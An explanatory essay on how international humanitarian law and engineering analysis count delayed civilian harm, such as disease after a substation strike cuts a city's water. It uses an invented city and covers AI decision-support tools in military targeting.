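# Counting Delayed Civilian Harm in AI-Assisted Targeting Decisions

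## How an attack harms people long after the strike

An attack in war can kill and injure civilians near the explosion, and the damage it leaves can later harm people many kilometres away. Lawyers, soldiers and aid workers call this later harm reverberating, indirect or second-order effects. A common example is disease after a waterworks loses power. Such harm may appear weeks or months after the attack, and it can exceed the immediate toll. To estimate it beforehand, military staff need some knowledge of law, engineering and epidemiology, and they now do part of their work with software that uses artificial intelligence (AI).

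In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a brief for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed recent wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. In all six, they found very large-scale damage to the services that civilians depend on. Energy was central because when power fails, water treatment, health care, refrigeration, telecommunications and banking fail too. The council works in all six places, so the brief shows that this pattern recurs, but not how common it is among the world's roughly 130 armed conflicts.

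### From a substation to a hospital ward

A substation changes the voltage of electricity and distributes it to nearby users. When an attack wrecks one, the pumps at a waterworks that depends on it stop, either at once or when the backup generators run out of fuel. Pressure in the pipes then falls, so taps run dry on upper floors and dirty groundwater can seep into cracked mains. Water treatment also stops, so any water that still flows may be unsafe.

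People need water before the repair is finished, so they drink whatever still comes from the taps or fetch it from wells and rivers. Some of this water contains sewage, especially if the sewage pumps relied on the same power supply. Within days some people have diarrhoea, and small children dehydrate fastest. Families take the sick to a hospital that the same substation supplied. It may have a generator for the operating theatre but no running water, and too little power for the laboratory and refrigerators. An illness that nurses could normally treat with clean water, salts and a drip now kills some of the patients. Because the contaminated water makes more people ill while the hospital is less able to treat them, the two together can kill more people than they would separately.

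The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works in war zones, has seen services fail like this for decades, in places including Afghanistan and Yemen (*Preventing and mitigating the indirect effects on essential services*, 2024). The ICRC divides every essential service into three components: hardware, people and consumables such as fuel, chlorine and medicines. An undamaged waterworks can therefore deliver no water because its operators have fled or its chlorine burned in a warehouse elsewhere. The number of people affected also depends on where in the system the damage occurs. The loss of a treatment plant upstream can cut off hundreds of thousands of people, while a break in a distribution line downstream usually affects one area.

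The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) maps such chains on three levels: the damage, the resulting change in services, and the effect of that change on people's well-being. Each level needs its own evidence. A satellite image may show a burnt transformer, but an assessor needs an engineer or the utility's records to establish how much water the city lost, and health data to establish who fell ill.

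### An invented city

One invented city makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It resembles no real place, and every figure in it is made up.

- The city has 500,000 inhabitants.
- One substation supplies both the armed forces and civilians, which makes it a dual-use object. It feeds a waterworks that serves 300,000 of the inhabitants.
- The waterworks has backup fuel for 2 days.
- Repair of the substation takes either 10 days (60% likely) or 60 days (40% likely).
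- Planners expect the blast itself to kill 2 civilians.

If nobody brings more fuel, the pumps stand still for 8 days in the first case and 58 in the second. That difference matters greatly to a household with a small child, even though the attack, the damage on the day and the 2 expected deaths from the blast are the same in both cases. Working out how many of the 300,000 people would fall ill or die requires a separate estimate, with its own data and margins of error.

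### Telling the kinds of harm apart

The terms overlap, and official documents do not always use them alike.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Death, injury or damage from the blast, heat and fragments, or from the debris they throw | Flying glass kills a passer-by |
| Indirect or reverberating harm | Harm that follows from the damage an attack does | A patient on a ventilator dies within the hour because the current fails |
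| Delayed harm | The part of the reverberating effects that appears days, months or years later | A child dies of diarrhoea three weeks after the pumps stop |
| Cumulative harm | Harm that builds up, and worsens, as one round of damage follows another | A second outage empties the water tanks that carried a district through the first |

A death is classed as direct or indirect by its cause, regardless of when it happens. Someone who dies of a blast wound a month after the attack is still a direct death. If the strike cuts the power and a patient on a ventilator dies almost at once, that death is indirect. An assessor who sorts deaths by date alone will misclassify both.

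"Indirect" and "reverberating" can safely be treated as synonyms. Figueiredo and Young (2024) treat them this way in *Understanding Civilian Harm from the Indirect or Reverberating Effects*, and add that researchers often prefer "reverberating" because it better conveys how effects lead to further effects and accumulate. Numbered labels are used less consistently. UNIDIR reads a NATO handbook on protecting civilians as using "second order" for flying debris and ground shock, which are direct effects, and "third order" for reverberating effects. The ICRC, however, reports that military doctrine often calls indirect effects first-, second- and third-order. When an assessment mentions "second-order effects", it is therefore worth checking how its writers define the term.

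Because harm accumulates, the same strike can do more harm in the fifth month of a war than in the first. The ICRC's *War in cities* (2017) considers a commander who knows, or should know, that earlier damage has disrupted a city's hospitals, water or electricity. That commander can reasonably foresee that further damage will hurt civilians more, and that more of them are likely to die indirectly. An estimate of civilian harm that assumes the city is intact will therefore be too low.

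### What the law asks before an attack

Under the law of armed conflict, the proportionality rule bans an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm (civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects) that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the rule binds all parties by custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule does not specify how many deaths are excessive.

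The duty to take precautions applies even when the expected harm would not be excessive. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, 2012). This can mean choosing a different target or means of attack. If a city is about to lose power, it can also mean helping civilians cope with the outage. The ICRC lists generators, fuel and emergency water trucks among the measures that keep people alive while a service is down.

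Under both rules, a commander is responsible for harm that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the decision, meaning harm that a reasonable commander could have expected from the information then available or obtainable. Lawyers still dispute how far into the future a commander must look, and how far along the chain of effects from a substation to a hospital ward.

### Who decides, and where software enters

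Armed forces usually choose a target in several steps. American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases that repeat and overlap. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several countries' doctrines into four stages. The table uses these four stages and the American division of labour.

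| Stage | Who acts | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The commander of the joint force sets objectives, priorities and limits | War games that shape the goals indirectly |
| Finding and studying targets | Intelligence staff analyse; the commanders of the air, land and sea components nominate targets; the joint commander or a delegate approves the list | Ranking and nominating targets; mapping infrastructure for estimates of civilian harm |
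| Carrying out the mission | Operations staff coordinate; units plan in detail and act | Tracking targets; comparing courses of action |
| Assessing the result | Component commanders and intelligence staff report on what the attack did | Damage assessments and after-action reports |

Two advisers matter particularly for delayed harm. In the American system, a civil-military operations staff identifies what is at stake for civilians and advises on how to protect them, and a military lawyer advises on the law and the force's rules of engagement. Neither is likely to know, for example, how long a pump runs on a tank of diesel. The ICRC therefore recommends that armed forces also consult engineers who understand water, wastewater and electrical systems.

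A decision-support system is software that gathers information, makes predictions or recommends actions for a human who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these three functions, and one system may perform any or all of them. In the invented city, software that gathers information would map the line from the substation to the waterworks. Software that predicts would give the odds of a 10-day and a 60-day repair, and software that recommends would rank the commander's options. Older systems ran on hand-written rules, but the present debate concerns those that use machine learning, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

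Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A false output from a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over one's own judgement, weakens this safeguard. The legal duty still rests with people. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC held that humans, not the system, must determine whether an attack is lawful, but accepted that well-designed tools may help to reduce civilian harm.

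Speed puts pressure on every stage. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill of the British defence institute RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds. It also quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. McAvoy and colleagues warn that AI-assisted systems already produce targets faster than people can validate them.

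The operation drew on decades of collected data, so 48 seconds was not the total time spent considering each target. Some forces also keep banks of targets ready before a war starts. Because a substation does not move, military staff may have years to study what depends on it. But a peacetime study would miss the generator that broke last month and the 50,000 displaced people who have since moved in, so the ICRC wants maps of essential services updated continuously as war damage accumulates.

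### Two questions

Every estimate of harm from an attack has an assessment window, the length of time after the attack over which harm is counted, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In the invented city, a one-day window includes the 2 deaths from the blast but no harm from the loss of water, because the pumps are still running on backup fuel. A 7-day window includes 5 days without pumping in both the short outage and the long one, so it gives no way to tell them apart. A 30-day window includes all 8 dry days of the short outage but only 28 of the 58 in the long one, and illness continues after the water returns. The standard military forecast, the collateral damage estimate, concentrates on harm to civilians near the target, but most of the 300,000 people who depend on the waterworks may live far from the substation.

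Software that forecasts delayed harm could also change what commanders decide. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, compares two assessments of an attack on a dual-use substation. In the traditional assessment, the length and extent of the blackout remain vague, and the commander has wide latitude over what counts as foreseeable. In the other, software models the load on the grid, estimates where the power will go out and for how long, and projects the effects on water and hospitals. Geairon argues that the law is the same in both cases, but the second commander has less room to claim ignorance, and others may expect more diligence.

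The argument is plausible, though it rests largely on analogy. Electricity companies and disaster planners use models of this kind, but, as Geairon acknowledges, the military versions remain largely undocumented in public. War also leaves gaps in the data, which Geairon fears will lead models to underestimate delayed harm. For example, informal routes that bring in aid appear in no database, so a model cannot count the loss when an attack cuts one. Some of the other gaps Geairon lists would have the opposite effect. A model that omits improvised repairs and neighbourhood wells would predict more deaths than occur. Either way, the output may look precise, and a commander in a hurry has little means of telling whether it is too high or too low.

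Even an accurate forecast may change nothing. It may arrive after the commander has approved the target, or come from a system that the staff have learned to ignore. Or the commander may believe it but give other considerations more weight. In the invented city, a staff that took the 40% chance of a 60-day repair seriously might look for another target, arrange fuel for the waterworks in advance, or go ahead as before. Comparing the forecast with the actual repair time would show whether the software was right about the outage, but not whether it made any difference to the people drinking the water. Finding that out would require comparing the decisions commanders make with and without the forecast.

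## Deciding which delayed harms the law counts

The duty to count delayed harm rests mainly on three articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its rules on proportionality and precautions bind them as customary international law. The articles are worded generally, with no reference to power cuts, epidemics or numbers of days, so lawyers have had to work out which later deaths a commander must take into account.

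### The three articles

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the harm it "may be expected to cause" would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count as harm, alone or in combination, but the wording doesn't limit when or where they occur. Much of the dispute over delayed harm arises because the rule requires the military advantage to be concrete and direct but doesn't require the same of the harm.

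Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and to call off an attack that would break the proportionality rule. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (Robinson and Nohle, 2016), by two ICRC legal advisers writing in their own names, identifies four duties that depend on an estimate of incidental harm. An attacker who leaves a death out of that estimate therefore fails to count it under any of the four.

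Article 54 protects objects that civilians need to survive, such as crops and drinking-water installations. An attacker may not destroy them to deny civilians food or water. The protection weakens when the enemy uses such an object in direct support of military action. Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that even then, the attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. No military advantage overrides that limit. The article's list of examples is open-ended but does not mention power stations, and an attacker who cuts the electricity to black out a headquarters is not trying to deny anyone water. Most attacks on electricity therefore fall to be judged under Articles 51 and 57.

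A commander may attack a substation only if it qualifies as a military objective. Duke University's *Is attacking the electricity infrastructure used by civilians always a war crime?* (2022) notes that power stations "usually" do under the US Law of War Manual. Lawyers have to judge each object separately, and the ICRC's *When the lights go out* (2023) points out that a grid consists of physically separate plants, substations and lines. Once a substation qualifies, the usual view is that all of it is a military objective, even if nearly all its current goes to homes. But Robinson and Nohle find considerable support among states and scholars for counting the loss of its civilian use, together with the effects of that loss. In the invented city, if the substation is a lawful target and the reverberating effects of attacking it do not count, the civilian harm to be weighed is little more than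 the 2 deaths expected from the blast.

### Foreseeability, cause and remoteness

Only harm that someone could foresee can be "expected". Robinson and Nohle apply the reasonable-commander test, under which neither hindsight nor the commander's private belief is decisive. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a similar test in 2003, and Israel has also accepted the reasonable-commander standard. This standard is slightly stricter than one based on an ordinary person. Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron, whom Robinson and Nohle cite, argue that an ordinary person may not realise that destroying electricity plants cuts off fresh water, but a commander should.

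Lawyers also disagree about how likely a harm must be to count. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood read "expected" as more likely than not. Robinson and Nohle reject this as too strict because, they say, even a 40% risk is foreseeable. In the invented city, the 60-day repair has a 40% chance. The staff could plan for the 10-day repair alone on Greenwood's reading, with 8 days without pumping. Robinson and Nohle's reading would also require them to include the possibility of 58 days without pumping in the assessment, whatever weight the commander then gives it.

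The attack must also cause the harm. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Gillard (2018) draws a two-step approach from other areas of international law. The first step is to establish that the act in fact leads to the outcome, and the second is to limit the consequences for which the actor is responsible. Some cyber warfare specialists have proposed a "but for" test, under which harm counts only if it would not have happened without the attack. Robinson and Nohle think this test suits an investigator who starts from a death and works back, but a targeting staff has to start from the substation and work forward.

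Robert Kolb's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (Lieber Institute, 2025) defines indirect harm by the number of causal steps between the impact and the damage. Kolb, a Geneva law professor who also advises the Swiss military command, argues that each further step makes the result less likely to be foreseeable. But one of Kolb's cases shows that the number of steps is only a rough guide. Aleppo, a Syrian city in a dry region, drew its drinking water from a station outside the town. An attack near the station could damage it and so cut off the city's water. That makes three steps, yet Kolb considers the outcome highly foreseeable even for an untalented commander.

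Remoteness is the most disputed of the three tests. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein holds that effects count only if they are both expected and "not too remote". Gillard leaves remoteness out because its supporters don't explain what it means or how it would limit the harm to be considered. Robinson and Nohle accept that some effects are too remote, but use foreseeability to decide which. The disagreement is therefore over whether a commander may ever ignore a foreseeable death, which only Dinstein's test would allow.

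### The American manual and its neighbours

The US manual is narrower than the British and Danish manuals. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* quotes section 5.12.1.3, which limits the expected harm to "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack". Remote harms "do not need to be considered". But the same section gives an example in which the loss of a power plant would cut off a hospital's electricity and kill patients soon afterwards, and those deaths count.

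Those deaths are indirect by any ordinary definition, so the limit seems to be time, but the manual gives no figure for "soon". Its examples of harm that is too remote are a family's loss of income after a relative dies and the loss of jobs when a factory burns down. As Just Security points out, the proportionality rule would not cover such losses anyway, because they are not deaths, injuries or damage to objects. The examples therefore don't show how to treat cases between a hospital patient who dies almost at once and a worker who loses a job, such as an epidemic several weeks after the attack.

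Older American documents are broader. In a 1999 legal assessment that looked back on the 1991 attacks on Baghdad's electricity supply, the Department of Defense concluded that a commander cannot properly weigh an attack on shared infrastructure without making a reasonable effort to find out whether civilians need it for public health and safety. In its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, the army told leaders to consider second- and third-order effects.

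The Department of Defense last updated the Law of War Manual in July 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023), the update revised the section on assessing information and added one on verifying targets. Although it was written after the update, the Just Security essay still quotes the old wording on remote harms and proposes replacing it with "direct or indirect harms reasonably foreseeable". No later edition appears to have made that change.

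| Position | Harm that counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US manual, section 5.12.1.3 | Immediate or direct foreseeable harm, including deaths soon after a hospital loses power | Remote harm |
| Dinstein | Expected effects | Effects that are too remote |
| British manual | Foreseeable effects, such as burning fuel that flows from a depot into homes | Foreseeability |
| Danish manual (2020) | Foreseeable harm with a causal link to the attack | Foreseeability and cause |
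| ICRC; Robinson and Nohle | Reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects, whenever they occur | Foreseeability |
| Gillard | Reasonably foreseeable harm that the attack causes | Foreseeability and cause |
| Schmitt | Reasonably foreseeable death, injury, illness and damage | Outer limits unclear |

The British example is less useful to an assessor than it seems, because burning fuel reaches a street within minutes and a supporter of the American wording could accept the example too. Schmitt considers it beyond dispute that an attacker must look past the immediate physical effects of an attack. The positions differ on harm that occurs in the weeks after an attack.

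### The argument for counting

The case for counting reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects has five premises:

1. The proportionality rule covers every expected civilian death, injury and piece of damage that an attack causes.
2. Death from disease is loss of life, and serious illness is injury.
3. An attack can cause a death by way of a failed service.
4. A reasonable commander can foresee some of these deaths.
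5. No unwritten limit of time or distance removes a death that the commander can foresee.

If all five hold, the commander must count those deaths.

The drafting history supports a broad reading of the rule. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, states rejected attempts to confine incidental harm to the immediate vicinity of the target. Later practice supports a similarly broad reading of when the harm may occur. In 2006, 76 states declared by consensus that the foreseeable effects of unexploded munitions are relevant to both proportionality and precautions, although such munitions can kill people years after an attack. This precedent is weaker evidence for deaths that follow from a power cut, because a farmer who steps on an unexploded bomblet is killed by the weapon, while a child with cholera dies because several services have failed. Gillard's *Some Reflections on the "Incidental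 Harm" Side of Proportionality Assessments* calls the first kind of effect "delayed" and the second "knock-on". The declaration shows that a death is not excluded merely because it comes late, but counting deaths caused by failed services requires a separate argument.

Few lawyers would deny that a death from disease is a loss of life. It is slightly less certain that illness without death counts as "injury". Robinson and Nohle include it. The Tallinn Manual, a study of the law on cyber warfare, includes serious illness and severe mental suffering, but not ordinary stress or anxiety.

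#### The limit on the advantage side

Opponents of an open-ended count argue that it is lopsided, because it includes only the attacker's concrete and direct gains but includes civilian harm however remote. The British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers suggested that the length of the period hardly matters as long as it is the same for military gains and civilian harm. Gillard also calls for the same timeframe for both, arguing, for example, that if unexploded bomblets keep enemy soldiers out of an area for months, months of harm to civilians must count as well.

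A shared timeframe is a problem because the attacker can make it short. If the commander in the invented city wants darkness for a 2-day assault, the period would end just as the waterworks ran out of fuel, and the estimate would include no days without water. Robinson and Nohle object more simply that the treaty puts "concrete and direct" before "military advantage" and nothing comparable before the harm. Limiting the advantage but not the harm is also less lopsided than it looks, because late harm is often uncertain and so may carry less weight, and even a large number of deaths breaks the rule only if it is excessive.

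#### When the enemy fails to repair the damage

A long outage may be partly the fault of the defender, who could have stored spare transformers or sent engineers sooner. Greenwood made a similar argument in 2002 that the long-term danger from unexploded munitions depends on when civilians return, how much the authorities care about them and who clears the ground, none of which the attacker can assess in advance. He would have counted only the risk during the attack and in the hours after it. The United States and Pakistan supported that view, while Brazil, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and others held that long-term effects count.

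Intervening decisions make harm harder to foresee, but some obstacles to repair are public knowledge. Robinson and Nohle mention the systematic denial of access to engineers and sanctions that keep out building materials. An attacker who knows of these should expect a longer outage. Kolb describes a military exercise with the opposite result. A commander reasonably expects a quick repair of light damage to a power station, but an exceptional shortage of parts prevents it. The commander could not have foreseen the shortage, so the additional harm was not expected.

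The two examples are consistent because in each the answer depends on what the commander knew or could have learned about repairs. In the invented city, the staff estimated a 40% chance of a 60-day repair, so they could not later call it a surprise. The defender's negligence does not release the attacker either, because under Article 51(8) one side's violations do not free the other from its duties towards civilians.

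#### Harm that no single attack causes

Suppose the invented city has a second substation that can also run the waterworks, so the pumps stop only when both substations are destroyed. If commanders assess the two strikes separately, the first seems to do no harm to the water supply and the second all of it.

The law partly deals with this. According to Gillard, when the advantage of one strike depends on others, the whole set counts as the "attack" in the proportionality assessment, and the staff must add up the harm across that set. So if one operation includes both substations because only a complete blackout is useful, its planners must count the loss of water. Where the strikes are independent, Gillard finds little support for adding their harm together. The Yugoslavia tribunal once suggested that a series of doubtful attacks might be unlawful when taken together, but critics objected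 that lawful attacks would then add up to an unlawful one.

Robinson and Nohle note that the next commander must still take existing damage into account, for example when a water treatment plant is already down to 50% of its capacity. This puts the burden on whoever strikes last. It does not cover the earlier strikes that used up the city's spare capacity, unless the duty of constant care applies to them. This objection exposes a larger gap in the present rules than the other objections to the argument do. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) includes cumulative harm among the subjects for legal reform.

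#### The burden on commanders

Kenneth Rizer, writing in a US Air Force journal in 2001, warned that an open-ended duty to consider indirect effects would open a "Pandora's box", because nobody could say where the duty ended. Sari (2025) argues more broadly in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that soldiers are unlikely to obey laws of war that they can follow only by losing. The negotiators shared this worry, and an ICRC representative defended the proportionality rule as a limited one that armies could follow in practice.

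Nobody in this debate proposes requiring commanders to predict everything, though Sari's warning would be a good reason to reject such a requirement. The reasonable-commander test already takes circumstances into account. A staff that has studied a substation for months can find out what it supplies, which a pilot with only minutes to assess an unexpected target may be unable to do. Kolb adds that a commander in real doubt need not assume the worst case. But under this standard commanders must actively seek available information about the effects of an attack, as Clark Orr of the Center for Civilians in Conflict stresses, and forecasting software may increase how much they can obtain.

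Past wars have also made it harder for planners to claim that they could not foresee delayed harm. Coalition attacks in 1991 cut Iraq's power capacity to 15% of its pre-war level, and by one estimate 70,000 civilians died as a result. Kolb thinks planners at the time may not have been able to foresee such long-term effects, but that these effects are now common military knowledge. If so, planners of an identical attack today would have to count more expected harm, even though the treaty has not changed.

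### Courts, commissions and a declaration

In Dublin in November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. It commits their armed forces to take account of reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects. That is close to the wording Just Security proposes for the American manual, and hard to reconcile with the manual's current wording. *The Destruction of Civilian Infrastructure and the Role of IHL Today* (Morais Figueiredo, 2026) notes that the declaration is not legally binding, and that assessments often stretch the military advantage and overlook reverberating harm. The ICRC gave a similar warning about assessments in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Protecting Civilian Infrastructure at Global IHL Initiative* (2026) urges states to count immediate, long-term and reverberating effects,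 and holds that the harm should never outweigh the advantage. This limit is stricter than the treaty's, which bans only excessive harm.

Judicial decisions on attacks against infrastructure give limited guidance on delayed harm. In May 2000 Ethiopian aircraft bombed the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, a new plant not yet in regular service. In 2005 a majority of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the plant was a military objective and the bombing lawful. It reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. Schmitt criticises this reasoning for blurring military advantage with political coercion. The commission based its decision on the plant's status and did not weigh deaths from a loss of electricity, so the award is weak authority for ignoring them. In the same award, the commission held Ethiopia liable for bombing the Harsile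 reservoir, a source of drinking water, and treated the relevant part of Article 54 as customary law.

A United Nations inquiry on Syria came closer to addressing the question when it examined a government airstrike that had damaged a spring. Gillard reports that the inquiry considered the effect on people in both government and opposition territory who depended on the water. It thus treated the loss of a service as part of the proportionality assessment.

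In March 2024, the International Criminal Court issued warrants for the Russian commanders Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network between October 2022 and March 2023. In June 2024, it issued warrants over the same strikes for the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The alleged crimes include directing attacks at civilian objects. For any installations that qualified as military objectives, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

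That is the strongest sign so far that damage to a power grid can support a charge of disproportionate attack. But a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and the court has not published the warrants, so outsiders cannot tell which later deaths, if any, the judges included. The crime is also narrower than the rule in the protocol, because the attacker must know that the attack will cause the harm, and the harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore violate Article 51 without being a crime the ICC can punish.

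### Threats to Iran's infrastructure

On 22 July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy one bridge or power plant in Iran each time Iranian forces fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt reads this as a threat of reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law again. In his view, the United States could not justify such attacks as reprisals, because it was not the victim of the violations it wanted to stop and had not met the other conditions. The attacks would therefore be unlawful unless each bridge or plant qualified as a military objective. Earlier, Trump had repeatedly threatened all Iranian infrastructure. The lawyer Benjamin Farley argues that carrying out those threats would violate the law of war because they make no distinction between military and civilian targets.

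Most of this debate concerns whether the power plants are lawful targets, and delayed harm comes up only after that question. But a threat that doesn't name a plant creates a problem for proportionality, because the effect of a blackout on hospitals, water treatment and sewage depends on which plant is lost. The threat therefore can't be based on an estimate of that harm, and someone would have to make one before each strike. An article in Lawfare traces the habit of treating a city's infrastructure as a single target to Second World War bombing, when planners did not justify each object separately.

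American legal positions would also open more of Iran's economy to attack than most states accept. The US manual counts objects that help sustain a war as military objectives, for example because they earn money from oil exports. Schmitt and most other commentators reject this because they consider the connection with military action too loose. An oil installation that fuels the armed forces can still be a military objective, and the long-term effects of attacking it then become important. After strikes on oil sites in Tehran, a writer for Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, argued that proportionality assessments must include wider environmental and systemic effects as well as immediate casualties. Under Article 51, pollution from such strikes counts to the extent that it kills or sickens people or damages civilian objects, and on a widely held view the environment is itself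 a civilian object.

Water became part of the dispute when Iran struck a desalination facility in Kuwait. Schmitt considers the protection in Article 54 particularly relevant to that strike, and he and the ICRC regard it as generally binding on all states by custom. The United States accepts the underlying ban on starving civilians but not every part of the article, so the two sides of this war could face arguments about which version of the rule applies. That disagreement matters less for proportionality, because an attacker who can foresee that people will fall ill without clean water must weigh that harm under the customary counterpart of Article 51, whatever the status of Article 54.

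### Three cases in the invented city

Suppose the attack on the single substation in the invented city goes ahead. A hospital's generator fails on day 2, and a patient on a ventilator dies. In week 6, cholera kills people who have been drinking from a river. Schools without water stay closed, and children lose weeks of lessons.

| Test | Hospital death on day 2 | Cholera deaths in week 6 | Lost schooling |
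|---|---|---|---|
| US manual | Count | Unclear; an attacker could call them remote | Does not count |
| More likely than not (Greenwood) | Counts if the generator will probably fail | Do not count if they depend on the 60-day repair | Does not count |
| Same period on both sides (Rogers) | Counts if the advantage lasts 2 days | Count only if the advantage lasts about 6 weeks | Does not count |
| Reasonable foreseeability (Robinson and Nohle; Gillard) | Counts if the staff could have learned of the risk | Count if the staff could have foreseen an outbreak | Does not count by itself |

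The hospital death is the easiest case. It closely resembles the US manual's example, and Kolb reaches the same result for hospitals whose batteries last a few hours, when repairs will take weeks and the patients cannot move elsewhere. If another hospital nearby had power and free beds, the expected number of deaths would fall, perhaps to none. An assessment should therefore record whether anyone checked the generator and the alternatives.

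The tests treat a cholera outbreak in week 6 differently. Week 6 begins on day 36, well after a 10-day repair would be finished but during a 60-day one. If the outbreak happens only in the longer outage, its probability cannot exceed the 40% probability of that outage. A "more likely than not" test therefore excludes it, however many people it might kill. A reasonable foreseeability test includes it if the staff knew, or could have found out, that cholera was present in the area.

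Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how specifically the staff describe it. They would struggle to predict cholera in one district in week 6, but could readily predict severe diarrhoea somewhere among 300,000 people without treated water. If the staff dismissed each named disease as too unlikely, an assessor should ask whether they considered waterborne disease as a whole. The rule requires a forecast of deaths and injuries, and a commander can foresee those without knowing which disease will cause them.

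Lost schooling is easy to foresee but falls outside the list in Article 51 because it is not death, injury or damage to an object. Kolb treats the loss of television broadcasts after NATO bombed a Belgrade station in 1999 the same way. However, many lawyers hold that an object that stops working has suffered "damage" even if it is physically intact, so a school that cannot open without water might count as damaged. That reading developed largely in debates about cyberattacks, and extending it to every building without running water would be a considerable step.

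Gillard nevertheless argues that commanders should consider consequences such as missed schooling under their general duty to spare civilians. So if two ways of cutting power to the military offer the same advantage, but one would close the schools for a week and the other for two months, the lost lessons are a reason to choose the shorter outage. They could not by themselves make the longer one disproportionate.

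## Tracing which services fail and for how long

A commander can foresee deaths from a lost water supply only if somebody first works out whether the supply will fail and for how long. That is mostly a job for engineers, who start from the damaged part, find out what depends on it, and estimate how soon a crew could repair or replace it.

### How far the loss spreads and how long it lasts

Every service needs hardware, people and consumables, so engineers have to check all three. Zeitoun and Talhami (2017), in *The impact of explosive weapons on urban services*, also sort the parts of a service by position. Upstream parts, such as a water treatment plant, produce what the service delivers. Midstream parts, such as a large reservoir, store it or carry most of it, and downstream parts bring it to homes. Damage further upstream usually affects more people. The same order applies less strictly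 to people and consumables. A treatment plant's staff and fuel are upstream, and the chlorine tablets in a family's kitchen are downstream.

Position explains how many people lose the service, but not for how long. Zeitoun and Talhami argue that the duration depends mainly on the state of the service before the attack, which they call its baseline resilience. This consists of redundancy (spare equipment and alternative routes) and the ability to respond (including trained staff and stocks of parts). They think the ability to respond may matter more, because a utility needs it to use its spare equipment. A temporary tank can restore some water storage within days, but equipment that must come from abroad may take months or more than a year.

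One of their hypothetical cases shows how partial damage can grow. A water treatment plant has six pumps, four that normally run and two in reserve. An attack damages three. The remaining three can deliver three quarters of the usual volume, so people near the end of the network may get less water. These pumps now run without a break and wear out sooner. If they fail too, the whole city loses its water.

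The scheme is based on field experience and utility records, and it ranks durations from "immediate" to "long-term" without giving numbers of days. In the 2017 draft, a service with high redundancy gets a longer outage than one with medium redundancy when the ability to respond is low, which looks odd. An assessor can use the scheme as a checklist, but needs evidence about the particular utility to estimate its outage.

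### Measuring the chain

After an attack, researchers can collect evidence in the order of UNIDIR's three levels: the damage, the change in services and the change in people's well-being. The first of the institute's two lists of indicators covers casualties, cities, health and education. Malaret Baldo and Batault (2022), in *Second Menu of Indicators to Measure the Reverberating Effects on Civilians*, add water and sanitation, food security, environmental damage and economic opportunity. They ask researchers to record how many households, businesses and facilities a service reaches, as well as how many plants have stopped. A water plant can stop without anyone losing water if another takes over.

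Malaret Baldo and Batault suggest repeating each measurement in widening rings around the explosion, such as at 10, 100 and 1,000 metres, and at set times, such as after a week, a month and a year. They accept that the effects do not spread in circles. Rings suit blast damage better than water supply, because two houses in the same ring may depend on different waterworks. For a lost service, a map of the supply area would be a better guide. The researchers also stress that a study's limits have no legal force, so a death in the thirteenth month can still count in law even if the study ended after twelve.

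It is harder to show that the attack caused the change. Suppose 90% of households in one district had running water before an attack, and 85% in a similar district. A month after the attack, the figures are 30% and 75%. The first district lost 60 percentage points, but the second lost 10 without being attacked, so researchers would attribute 50 points to the attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if water access was changing at a similar rate in both districts beforehand. It also fails if the attack affects the second district. If families from the first district moved there and overloaded its pumps, the 50-point estimate is too low.

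### A model of dependence

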